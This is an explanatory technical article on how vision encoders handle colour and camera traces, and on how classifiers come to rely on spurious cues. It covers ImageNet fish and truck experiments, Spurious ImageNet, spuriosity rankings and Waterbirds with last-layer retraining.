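These results weaken the case for colour jitter by showing that a network trained without it need not be much worse at other tasks. They do not show that removing it would help the nursery, because the study did not test whether a probe could read petal colour better from the crops-only versions. Those versions also dropped blurring and flipping, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of colour jitter, and they were slightly worse at identifying species.

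### Near-perfect scores

DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, has 6.7 billion weights. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) compared it with other large networks by freezing each one and training a linear probe on its features. DINOv3, DINOv2 and SigLIP all scored 99.7% on the Oxford flowers dataset.

SigLIP belongs to a family that began with CLIP. Each model has an image network and a text network, trained together so that a photograph and its caption get similar representations. The user can then classify a photograph without any labelled examples by comparing it with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name. This is called *zero-shot* classification. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt, 2026) reports that CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on the flowers is 75.2%.

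The two families treat colour differently in pretraining. DINOv3 scales up DINOv2's training method, so it probably uses the same colour changes. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) reports that CLIP and SigLIP train without such strong alterations.

| Model | Test | Colour jitter in pretraining | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Linear probe | Probably | 99.7% |
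| DINOv2 | Linear probe | Yes | 99.7% |
| SigLIP | Linear probe | None, or weak | 99.7% |
| CLIP | Zero-shot | None, or weak | 75.2% |

None of these networks was fine-tuned on flowers. On the collection's usual test set of 6,149 photographs, 99.7% accuracy leaves about 18 errors. Other networks in the same comparison scored 99.5% or 99.6%, a difference of a dozen photographs at most, yet their accuracy at identifying aircraft models ranged from 81.6% to 92.0%. Flower scores are no longer useful for ranking the best networks. They are also no use for measuring how colour jitter affects these networks, since DINOv2 and SigLIP get the same score.

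Large models do not always score this high. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), a linear probe on the output of a plain vision transformer with 307 million weights scored 89.9% on flowers. A probe on values inside the network's last layer scored 91.9%, so some of the information was easier to read before the final output. Flowers were still the easiest of the study's 18 image sets.

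A score of 99.7% limits how many pairs of flowers a network can confuse. If two of the 102 kinds differed only in hue, a network that recorded no hue would get about half their photographs wrong. If all kinds were equally common in the test, those errors would make up 1/102 of the total, and the network could not score above about 99%. So either the collection has no such pair, or the network keeps enough colour to separate it. The first explanation is more likely, because Singh and colleagues' network could identify many of the flowers in grey.

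These scores may also be partly due to the models having seen similar photographs in training. For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues selected 1.689 billion images from about 17 billion posted publicly on Instagram, aiming to cover as many subjects as possible. They added others that resembled images in existing research collections, and also trained on a larger version of ImageNet. Nilsback and Zisserman's photographs came mostly from the web, so similar photographs, or even copies, could be in such a training set. It would not include their labels, but the network could still have learnt features suited to those flowers.

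The choice of training images had a large effect on how accurately species were identified. In shorter trial runs, accuracy on the 2021 version of iNaturalist was 70.1% after pretraining on the unselected pool and 86.0% after pretraining on images chosen for their resemblance to research collections. Such selection seems unnecessary for the flowers. Web-DINO, another large network trained with the DINOv2 method but without this kind of selection, scored 99.6% on them. On 200 bird species it reached only 78.9%, compared with 92.4% for DINOv3. Ordinary web images probably contain plenty of flowers, and those in the Oxford collection are fairly easy to tell apart.

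### Naming flowers in words

Many people now ask chatbots to identify what is in a photograph. The *vision-language models* behind these chatbots usually process the image with a network called the encoder, then pass the output through a small connecting network into a language model. Even when the encoder represents a flower well, the chatbot can misname it if the language model does not connect that representation with the right word.

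Ghosh and colleagues tested 15 vision-language models on flowers, pets, food and ImageNet's general classes. They turned each photograph into a question with five answers: the correct name and the four wrong names that a separate CLIP-type model scored highest. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The wrong answers were hard to rule out, since cutting the options from 102 to five raised CLIP's accuracy on flowers only from 75.2% to 78.3%.

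Most of the vision-language models did much worse than their own encoders. Averaged over the four image sets, Molmo got 68.4% right, while its encoder, a version of CLIP, got 86.7% when paired with CLIP's text network to match images to names. The best model tested, Qwen2-VL, was 4.6 points behind its encoder. Performance on general questions about images predicted naming accuracy poorly. CogVLM and a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model both averaged nearly 48% on eight general tests, but CogVLM scored 77.3% on naming and LLaVA scored 58.1%.

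All 15 models are small by 2026 standards, with 7 to 13 billion weights, and the best known date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to the largest current systems. The gap in performance between a model and its own encoder is more informative, because it shows that information can be present in the encoder and go unused later. The rose classifier similarly makes too little use of the colour information it has.

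### Encoder or language model

To find where the errors come from, Ghosh and colleagues built vision-language models from a standard recipe and swapped one part at a time. The recipe has one stage in which the model learns to caption images and another in which it learns to follow instructions. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Change | Naming | General questions |
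|---|---|---|
| Better language model | +7.5 | +7.4 |
| Better encoder, with captioning stage | +4.5 | +1.2 |
| Better encoder, no captioning stage | +2.8 | −2.5 |

A better language model helped equally with naming and general questions. All the models answered in the requested format, so the gain probably came from the language model's extra information about the candidate names. A better encoder helped mainly with naming, and helped more if the model had first been trained on captioning. Training the language model during caption training, instead of only the connecting network, added another 5.5 points on naming without lowering the general scores.

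Both sides therefore cause errors, but they need different fixes. If the encoder does not separate two flowers, the language model cannot tell them apart. If the encoder does separate them, as the 86.7% for Molmo's encoder suggests it often did, the model still lacks a link from the encoder's representation to the flower's name. More captioned photographs can supply that link.

Names are a particular obstacle for the nursery, because a language model may have been trained on very little text about two commercial rose varieties. The nursery could instead ask the model for the petal colour and use that to look up the variety. The answer would then depend on how well the model identifies colour, which a test of species names does not measure.

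*ColorBench* (2025) tests colour perception in vision-language models with 5,814 questions in 11 tasks. Some questions can be answered only from the colours in an image. Others test whether a model still answers correctly when the colours change but the right answer does not, using an original image and nine recoloured copies for each question. A model that detected no colour would easily pass the second kind of question but fail the first, so both results are needed to judge a model. For example, recolouring a photograph of roses should change the answer to "Which variety is this?" but not the answer to "How many roses are there?"

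An ordinary classifier learns from its labels whether colour matters, and this is fixed after training. A vision-language model receives a question along with the image, so it can use colour for one question and ignore it for the next. It can do this only if its encoder preserves colour information, so an encoder that is strongly invariant to colour is a poor basis for such a model.

### Traces of the camera

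Some encoders keep details that are much harder to see than a petal's colour. Ramos and colleagues froze 47 encoders and trained linear classifiers on their outputs to detect photo processing such as JPEG compression and sharpening, whose effects people often cannot see. With the best CLIP-type encoders, the classifiers identified both the compression level (out of six) and the sharpening level (out of three) in ImageNet photographs with over 80% accuracy. Guessing would give 17% for compression and 33% for sharpening. Self-supervised encoders generally kept the least of this information.

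The encoders also kept information about the camera. People may use different cameras for different subjects, so the content of a photograph could reveal which type of camera took it. The team therefore hid the central 90% of each photograph, after which the encoders could hardly recognise any objects. Using only the remaining border, most CLIP-type encoders could still distinguish smartphone pictures from those of other cameras more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

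Matching photographs with captions does not obviously require a record of compression or camera type. If encoders trained on this task still keep such faint and apparently useless details, they probably keep the roses' colour too, since colour is much more visible and captions often mention it. This is an inference from other features, and it is weaker for self-supervised encoders, which lose more of the compression and camera traces and often train with colour jitter.

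The traces can also cause errors. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used one picture of each pair to search for the other. One encoder found the right picture almost every time when the other pictures in the search came from a different type of camera than the query. When they came from the same type as the query, its success rate dropped below 85%, because it sometimes ranked one of them above the matching picture.

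Compression had a similar effect. In one search with a CLIP-type encoder, four of the ten photographs ranked most similar to the query showed the right kind of object when all the photographs had the same compression. That number rose to eight when only photographs of the right kind of object shared the query's compression, and fell to two when only the other photographs did.

If a nursery photographed its red roses with a phone and its yellow ones with an old camera, a probe trained on those photos could partly learn to recognise the camera. Altering images more strongly during pretraining would make this less likely. Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-type model with and without such alterations, and the representation had weaker traces of the camera when the alterations were used. But if they included strong colour jitter, they could also weaken how well the representation captures the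 roses' colour.

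## People holding fish, logos on trucks: misleading cues in ImageNet

A trace of the camera misleads a classifier only if one type of camera goes with one label in the training photographs. Many other cues in ImageNet go with particular labels, and most are easy to see. Anglers like to pose with a large catch, so people appear more often in ImageNet's photographs of coho salmon and sturgeon than in those of goldfish. If a network's features represent people strongly and fish weakly, a classifier built on them can use the angler to narrow down the kind of fish, much as the nursery's classifier used the brick wall to pick out red roses.

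Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) reported this problem in networks pretrained without class labels, in the preprint *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the posture of the person asking.) *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in March 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*. The figures below come from the preprint.

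### Attributing similarity to pairs of regions

The team wanted to know why a network represents two photographs as similar. They measured similarity by multiplying the two representations number by number and adding up the results:

$$y = \sum_k \varphi_k(x)\,\varphi_k(x')$$

An older technique, *layer-wise relevance propagation*, divides a single number in a representation among the parts of the photograph. It works backwards through the network, giving each unit in the layer below a share in proportion to its contribution, until it reaches the pixels. The team's method, BiLRP, does this for both photographs and multiplies the shares:

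$$R_{ij} = \sum_k r_{ik}\, r'_{jk}$$

Here $r_{ik}$ is the part of $\varphi_k(x)$ that comes from region $i$ of the first photograph, and $r'_{jk}$ is the part of $\varphi_k(x')$ that comes from region $j$ of the second. If $R_{ij}$ is large, those two regions together account for much of the similarity.

Suppose photographs A and B each show an angler with a salmon, and the representation of each photograph has two numbers. The first number is 3 for A, with 2.7 coming from the angler and 0.3 from the fish, and 2 for B, with 1.8 from the angler and 0.2 from the fish. The second number comes entirely from the fish and is 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B. The similarity is 3 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 6.2, and BiLRP divides it as follows.

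| | Angler in second photograph | Fish in second photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Angler in first photograph | 4.86 | 0.54 |
| Fish in first photograph | 0.54 | 0.26 |

The pair of anglers accounts for 78% of the similarity and the pair of fish for 4%. The calculation doesn't require labels or a guess at the misleading cue beforehand, but someone still has to look at the result and recognise the angler.

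### Sixteen kinds of fish

Kauffmann and colleagues applied BiLRP to four 50-layer networks: CLIP, SimCLR, Barlow Twins and, for comparison, a network trained on ImageNet's labels. Barlow Twins resembles SimCLR but has a different way of stopping all photographs from getting the same representation. When the team compared photographs of coho salmon, most of the similarity came from people's faces in CLIP and from people's bodies in SimCLR and Barlow Twins. None of these three responded much to the fish, while the supervised network responded mainly to the fish.

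The researchers then trained a linear classifier on each representation to distinguish ImageNet's 16 classes of fish. To test the effect of people, they used an object detector to select the test photographs with people in them. They reweighted these photographs so that no class counted for more than ten. This weakens the link between people and particular kinds of fish.

| Network | All fish photographs | With people, reweighted | Without people |
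|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| SimCLR | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| Supervised | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

The photographs with and without people make up the whole test set, so without reweighting their accuracies would average out to the figure in the first column. All four networks score below that figure on both subsets, so part of each drop comes from the changed mix of classes. The supervised network lost 2.0 points on photographs with people. SimCLR lost 3.6, but it did just as badly on photographs without people, so its accuracy is weak evidence that people mislead it. The subset with people also counts as at most 160 photographs after reweighting, so a loss of 3.6 points amounts to about six photographs. Barlow Twins is a clearer case, losing 7.5 points on photographs with people and 2.0 on those without.

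The types of error support the team's interpretation better than the accuracies do. Six classes, including coho, sturgeon and stingray, have the most people in their photographs. When SimCLR and Barlow Twins mislabelled a fish in a photograph with people, they assigned it to one of these six classes more than 70% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the supervised network.

Even the Barlow Twins features must contain a good deal of information about fish. A classifier built on them got 75.6% right on photographs that all contain people, although the presence of a person cannot distinguish the 16 classes and guessing would be right about 6% of the time. BiLRP shows what contributes most to similarity, but a linear classifier can also use weak features that contribute very little, just as a linear probe can separate roses that nearest neighbours confuse.

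### A logo on every truck

The truck experiment is easier to interpret because it makes only one change to the test photographs. Some ImageNet photographs of garbage trucks have a logo with text in the lower left corner. BiLRP showed that CLIP relied on this logo when it represented two such photographs as similar, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins responded to the truck. Kauffmann and colleagues trained linear classifiers on ImageNet's eight truck classes, then inserted a similar logo into all 400 test photographs.

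Adding the logo lowered the accuracy of the classifier built on CLIP from 85.0% to 80.5%. None of the other three networks lost more than 0.6 points. With the logo present, 55.1% of CLIP's errors (about 43 of 78) were other kinds of truck labelled as garbage trucks. For the other networks, the share was below 15%. CLIP had the highest accuracy of the four on the unaltered photographs, so anyone choosing a network by an ordinary test would have picked the one with this fault.

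Text can mislead a classifier in medicine too. The team used the representation from PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on radiology images and their captions, to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Most of the X-rays without COVID-19 came from one hospital's collection, and all the other images came from a collection with many sources. Overall accuracy, with both classes counted equally, was 88.6%. The classifier labelled every test image from the single hospital correctly, but in the mixed collection it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 X-rays without it. That is 40%, though the true rate is uncertain with so few images. Using BiLRP, the team traced the similarity between positive cases to lettering and other marks on the images.

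### Why the networks respond to different cues

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the differences to the pretraining tasks. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match two crops of the same photograph. An angler in the middle is likely to appear in both crops, so features that represent the angler are enough for a match. A logo in the corner often falls outside the crop and is little help. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and faces and lettering are often useful clues to the caption. The explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it by retraining the networks with different crops or captions.

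The supervised network was more stable, but unlike the other three, it had been trained on ImageNet labels for all 16 fish classes and all eight truck classes, so it had already been trained to tell a coho from a sturgeon, for example. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well a supervised network would make distinctions its labels don't cover. The supervised network's representation was also flawed. BiLRP matched the wheels of one truck with the roof of another, which suggests that the network had merged the parts of a truck into a general response to the class.

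The team repaired CLIP without retraining it. Each *feature map* in an early layer records where one pattern occurs in the photograph. The team ranked these maps by how strongly they responded to text and deleted those that responded most strongly.

| Feature maps deleted | Trucks, original | Trucks with logo |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
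| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

Deleting five or ten maps removes the effect of the logo without reducing accuracy, but deleting 20 also damages features that the classifier needs. This repair suits a cue that the network represents too strongly and the task does not need. Kauffmann and colleagues did not try it on the fish, where deleting features for people would still leave the fish features weak.

### Labelling what single units respond to

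BiLRP compares photographs two at a time, which is slow for a collection of 1.28 million. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) instead examined individual numbers in the representation. They used a 50-layer network that had undergone *adversarial training*, in which the computer slightly alters each training photograph in whatever way most increases the network's error. Individual numbers in such a network's representation tend to correspond to patterns that people can recognise, such as water or a bird's head.

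The representation has 2,048 units, too many to inspect for every class. To find the ones that matter most, Singla and Feizi multiplied each unit's average response to photographs that the network assigned to class $i$ by its weight in the final layer:

$$\text{importance}_{ij} = \bar{r}_j(i)\; w_{ij}$$

The study covered the top five units for each of 232 classes, or 1,160 class-unit pairs. For each pair, five paid workers saw the five photographs that activated the unit most strongly, heatmaps of the regions responsible, and versions of the photographs altered to exaggerate whatever the unit responds to. The unit counted as core for that class if most workers decided it responded to the main object, and as spurious if most chose a separate object or the background.

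The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 pairs to be spurious, across 93 classes. In three classes (space bar, miniskirt and seat belt), all five units were spurious. Singla and Feizi then took the 65 photographs in each class that activated a unit most strongly, and had workers compare the heatmaps for the five with the strongest activation and the five with the weakest. For 152 of the 160 spurious pairs, most workers agreed that both sets showed the same thing, so labels based on five photographs can apply to many more.

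To measure how much ordinary networks depend on these regions, the researchers added random noise to them and left the rest of the photograph nearly unchanged. An ordinary 50-layer network correctly labelled 95.4% of photographs of drakes. Noise on any spurious region, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points. Noise on a core region, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In photographs of sticking plasters, noise on the fingers lowered accuracy by 41.5 points. On average, the four networks tested lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core ones.

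The noise test hides what was in a region, but it adds unfamiliar speckle, which may cause some of the lost accuracy. The test also doesn't show whether the network would predict "drake" from water alone.

### Photographs with the cue and without the object

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful if it can make a classifier predict a class when no object of that class is present. They looked for real photographs in which this happens.

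They also started from an adversarially trained network but used combinations of units. With 2,048 units for 1,000 classes, one unit often has to serve several classes, and the top five units for a class may all respond to much the same photographs. For the hummingbird, the top five units in a network like Singla and Feizi's all missed the bird feeder. Neuhaus and colleagues multiplied each number in the representation by its final-layer weight for the class, then used *principal component analysis* to find the directions in which the class's training photographs differ most. The score for class $k$ becomes

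$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l(x) + \text{constant}$$

where $\alpha_l(x)$ is the contribution of direction $l$. In one of the hummingbird directions, the contribution is high when the photograph shows a feeder. A feeder is visible in 15% of the hummingbird training photographs, and part of one in another 15%.

To check a direction, a computer alters a plain grey image to increase that contribution. If the result shows a feeder without a bird and the network classifies it as "hummingbird" with high confidence, the feature is probably harmful. One researcher inspected ten directions for each of the 1,000 classes, which took about 13 hours, and a second researcher checked every direction the first had marked. They agreed on 322 harmful features in 230 classes.

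The team then searched nine million photographs from another collection, OpenImages, for ones that showed the cue without the object. Four networks, three of them ordinary, labelled feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. They also labelled some bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, although "bee" is an ImageNet class. An ordinary accuracy test would rarely reveal the koala error, because every ImageNet photograph is supposed to show one of the dataset's classes, and eucalyptus is not one of them.

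The team used these searches to build *Spurious ImageNet*, which has 75 photographs for each of 100 features. A network's score is how often it gives a photograph of the class, such as a hummingbird, a higher probability for that class than it gives a photograph with only the cue. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The team included a photograph only if at least two of four networks had mislabelled it, so the scores are useful for comparing networks but don't measure how often such errors happen in ordinary use.

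### Subtracting the cue from the score

Because the class score is a sum, it is possible to take out the part that comes from a misleading cue. The correction, SpuFix, subtracts the contributions of the harmful directions $S_k$ whenever they are positive:

$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max(\alpha_l(x),\, 0)$$

Suppose a photograph of a bee on a feeder scores 9 for "hummingbird" and 7 for "bee", and the feeder contributes 4 of the 9. After the correction "hummingbird" scores 5, so the answer is "bee". A real hummingbird at a feeder might score 14 for "hummingbird" and 3 for "bee". It loses the same 4 points and keeps its label. (The scores are invented.)

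Neuhaus and colleagues also transferred the correction to other networks. For each harmful direction, they looked for the one in the new network whose values varied most closely with it across the class's training photographs. This requires no retraining or new labels. In the table, ViT-B and ViT-L are vision transformers, which process a photograph as a set of small patches.

| Network | Pretraining images | Score | With SpuFix |
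|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet21k | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet21k | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| ViT-L, CLIP | LAION-2B | 0.912 | 0.914 |

SpuFix closes 36% of the gap to a perfect score in the network where the team found the cues, but only 2% to 21% in the others. It lowers ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points in the original network and by at most 0.1 points in the others. Neuhaus and colleagues count some of that loss as an improvement. In test photographs labelled "puck", for instance, the puck is often outside the cropped picture, so a network can give the expected answer only by using the surroundings.

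Pretraining on ImageNet21k helped ViT-B much more than the correction did. ImageNet21k has separate classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so training pushes the model to distinguish a feeder from a hummingbird. It also has many more photographs, and the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed. Even after this pretraining, flags and shop fronts remained misleading cues for flagpoles and bookshops.

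### Ranking photographs by their misleading cues

Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, extended the labelling of single units to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Workers judged 5,000 pairs of class and unit and found 630 spurious pairs in 357 classes. Neuhaus and colleagues had found just over half as many, mainly because they counted a cue only if it triggered the class by itself.

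For each photograph, Moayeri and colleagues measured how strongly it activates the spurious units $S(c)$ of its class $c$:

$$\text{spuriosity}(x) = \frac{1}{|S(c)|} \sum_{i \in S(c)} \frac{r_i(x) - \mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

Here $r_i(x)$ is the response of unit $i$, and $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ are its mean and standard deviation over class $c$. Otters in water rank near the top of their class and otters on land near the bottom. A unit can be core for one class and spurious for another. The unit that responds to flowers, for example, is core for the daisy but spurious for the monarch butterfly.

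The researchers compared accuracy on the ten highest and ten lowest photographs of each class in ImageNet's validation set. All 89 networks they tested did worse on the photographs without the cues, by 10 to 30 points on average. Some of this difference may have other causes, since an otter in an unusual place may also be small or half hidden. (The team reduced the gap to below five points in five networks by retraining only the final layer on photographs with few misleading cues.)

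In 15.7% of the classes, accuracy was lower when the spurious feature was prominent. Accuracy on "car wheel" was 54.2 points lower when the body of the car was prominent, because the car better matches one of ImageNet's car classes. Nearly two thirds of the spurious features are core for some other class, so a cue that helps with one label is often evidence for another. Many photographs in the worst-affected classes show two objects, and some arguably have the wrong label.

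### Training data or training method

Networks that differed in design and training tended to have large gaps on the same classes. Moayeri and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.69 between the class gaps of every pair of networks. The gaps also varied 3.1 times as much between classes as between networks. They concluded that the training data matters far more for these biases than how a network trains. Neuhaus and colleagues also attributed the problem mostly to the training set, because cues found in one network misled others. Kauffmann and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite about unsupervised networks, arguing that the effects come less from the data than from the training method.

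The studies disagree partly because they varied different things. Apart from the CLIP versions, all 89 networks learnt from ImageNet, so Moayeri and colleagues compared training methods on the same data and could not directly measure the effect of different data. A correlation of 0.69 means that one network's gaps account for only about half of the variation in another's. Some of the rest is chance, since each class's gap depends on only 20 photographs, but training methods may also explain part of it.

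SimCLR, Barlow Twins and the supervised network in the fish experiment all learnt from ImageNet, but SimCLR and Barlow Twins responded mainly to people, while the supervised network responded mainly to fish. That difference must come from how they were trained, including whether the training used labels. CLIP's response to logos is harder to trace to one cause because both its training task and its training images were different from those of the other networks.

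The two conclusions can fit together because the labelled photographs determine which cues are associated with a class, and pretraining affects how easily a classifier can use each cue. In the logo experiment, every classifier learnt from the same truck photographs, in which the logo was associated with garbage trucks, but only the one built on CLIP depended heavily on it. CLIP's response to text would have done little harm if the logo had been equally common on all types of truck.

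Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, compared vision transformers trained on ImageNet with and without labels. They report that the training method substantially affected how much networks of the same design relied on misleading cues. They also identified classes in which many photographs misled several of the networks, often through watermarks or backgrounds, which suggests that the data contributes too.

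### Detection in transformers and closed systems

Kang and colleagues' method uses a property of the transformer itself. The network they describe divides a photograph into 196 square patches and turns each into a list of numbers called a *token*. Unlike a convolutional network, it can process a photograph with a token missing. The researchers remove one token at a time and record how far the probability of the correct class falls:

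$$\Delta_k = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k}$$

Blacking out a patch would add a black square to the picture, and the network might respond to the square. Removing the token avoids this.

The researchers then compare tokens inside and outside a box drawn around the object. One measure divides the average $\Delta_k$ outside the box by the average inside, and the other does the same with the largest values. Suppose the average is 0.002 outside and 0.010 inside. The first measure is then 0.2, which makes the photograph look harmless. But if one token outside, on a watermark, has a value of 0.15 and the largest value inside is 0.05, the second measure is 3. A value of 1 would already mean that the outside matters as much as the object.

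The method counts everything inside the box as part of the object, which may include an angler's hands in the box around a fish. Large cues are also easy to miss. If a brick wall fills 100 patches, removing one leaves 99 with the same information.

All these methods need access to the inside of a network, or at least the ability to remove its tokens, but companies often sell image classifiers as online services that return only labels and probabilities. In *UNBOX*, Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026) developed a method for such classifiers. A language model writes a short description, an image generator draws it, and the classifier returns the probability of the class under investigation. The language model then revises the description based on whether the probability rose or fell and how far it still is from a high value. After many rounds, the words in the most successful descriptions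 suggest what the classifier associates with the class.

Carnemolla and colleagues tested this method on ImageNet and on two collections with known misleading cues, and report that it is competitive with methods that have access to a network's weights or training data. The results still depend on the image generator. If it usually adds a bird when the description mentions a feeder, we can't tell from a high probability for "hummingbird" whether the classifier used the bird or the feeder, so someone has to look at the generated pictures as well as the words. A list of words is also a poor guide to missing features, because a classifier that ignores petal colour may give a red rose and a yellow one the same high probability.

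## Waterbirds: the useful features are there but the background wins

When a classifier follows a misleading cue, it may lack the better feature, or it may have that feature but give it too little weight. Ordinary photographs make it hard to tell which, because the cue and the object usually appear together. Waterbirds, a collection of composite photographs, avoids this problem because its makers chose the background for each bird.

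In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues cut the birds out of an existing collection of photographs of 200 species and pasted them onto photographs of scenery. The classifier must label each bird as a waterbird (seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards) or a landbird (all other species). The water backgrounds show oceans or lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training photographs, 95% of the birds of each type have the matching background.

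| Training photographs | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule based only on the background correctly classifies 4,555 of the 4,795 training photographs (95%). In the test photographs, half the birds of each type are on land and half on water, which gives enough examples of the combinations that are rare in training. The average accuracy weights the four combinations of bird type and background by their share of the training set. Waterbirds on land have a weight of only 1.2%, so a classifier could mislabel every one of them and still average almost 99%.

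Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a 50-layer network, pretrained on ImageNet, on these photographs. Its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. It labelled every training photograph correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, so it had evidently memorised many of the exceptions without learning a rule that covers new ones. Worst-group accuracy fell further when they prevented this memorisation, to 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights and to 6.7% when they stopped training after a single pass through the photographs. As in the rose example, both methods favour the cue that is easiest to use.

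### Why training leans on the background

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) describes a common explanation. Once a network can confidently label most photographs from the background, its error on them is close to zero, so further training does little to make it use the bird.

The push from one photograph is proportional to 1 minus the probability the network assigns to the correct label. As a simplified example, suppose the network starts at 50% for every photograph and then learns to use only the background, which makes it 95% sure of whichever label usually goes with that background. Adding up the pushes gives the following totals.

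| Photographs | Number | At the start | With background learnt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird | 4,555 | 2,278 | 228 |
| Background does not match | 240 | 120 | 228 |

The matching photographs now contribute a tenth as much training signal as before. The 240 exceptions supply half of the remaining signal, and a large network can fit them individually, using incidental details of each picture.

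Li and colleagues measured this effect in a network trained to detect toxic online comments. The signal from typical comments soon vanished, while that from the exceptions started high and then decayed. They did not publish the same measurement for Waterbirds. The explanation also assumes that the network learns the background first. This is plausible, since forest and water fill much of the picture and differ in colour and texture, whereas the difference between a gull and a crow may lie in the bill and feet.

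### Birds on plain grey

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether their networks had lost the features of the bird by showing them the same birds on uniform grey. A network without those features would have no basis for classifying these images. They made several versions of the training set, varying how often the background matched the bird. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

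| Background in training | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Plain grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without mismatched backgrounds recognises birds on a grey background almost as well as one trained on grey backgrounds. It has learned the bird's features, but the background outweighs them when the two conflict. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the class scores for a composite photograph are close to the sum of the separate scores for the bird and the background, as in the rose classifier with two numbers.

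The network in the bottom row was trained on birds against plain grey, so it could not have learnt from these photographs that waterbirds go with water. Yet its worst-group accuracy on images with backgrounds is only 75.2%, about the same as with the usual training set. Part of the ordinary network's drop in accuracy may therefore come from clutter that it has not learnt to ignore, or from links between birds and scenery that it learnt from ImageNet.

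### Retraining the final layer

If the problem lies in the final layer, replacing that layer should fix it. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on the skewed photographs in the usual way, froze it and discarded its final layer. They then trained a new final layer on a small set of validation photographs, with equal numbers from all four groups. A penalty on the weights drove many of them to exactly zero, so the layer could drop irrelevant features. They repeated this ten times with different balanced subsets and averaged the resulting weights.

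They compared the result with *group DRO*, a method that Sagawa and colleagues had applied to the whole network. Ordinary training minimises the average error, whereas group DRO minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\left[\ell(\theta; x, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $P_g$ for the photographs of group $g$ and $\ell$ for the error on one photograph. The method needs a background label for every training photograph. It also needs strong limits on memorising, because once a network fits every training photograph, no group is left with errors to reduce.

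| Method | Background labels needed | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 98.1% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| New final layer | Validation set | 92.9% | 94.2% |

Retraining one layer does slightly better than group DRO and takes far less computation. The average falls by about four points because the background really is a good clue when it matches 95% of the time, and the new layer gives up most of that help. (The starting figure for ordinary training varies from 60% to 75% between studies of nominally the same network, so small differences between methods mean little.)

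Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, then tested whether group DRO produces better features or only a better final layer. With their original final layers, the ordinary network scored 68.8% on the worst group and the group DRO network scored 90.6%. After the researchers trained a new final layer for each, the scores were 91.1% and 90%. Nearly all of group DRO's advantage therefore came from how its final layer weighted the features.

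A higher worst-group score can also hide a loss of accuracy in another group. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) repeated the Waterbirds experiment and raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 72.86% to 92.55%. Accuracy on landbirds on water also rose, as expected if the classifier relied less on the background. The same method was then applied to photographs of skin lesions, where a patch on the skin was the misleading cue. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.38% to 85.84%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch dropped significantly. The retrained layer may partly have become more likely to predict "malignant" whenever there was no patch, which would mean it was still using the cue.

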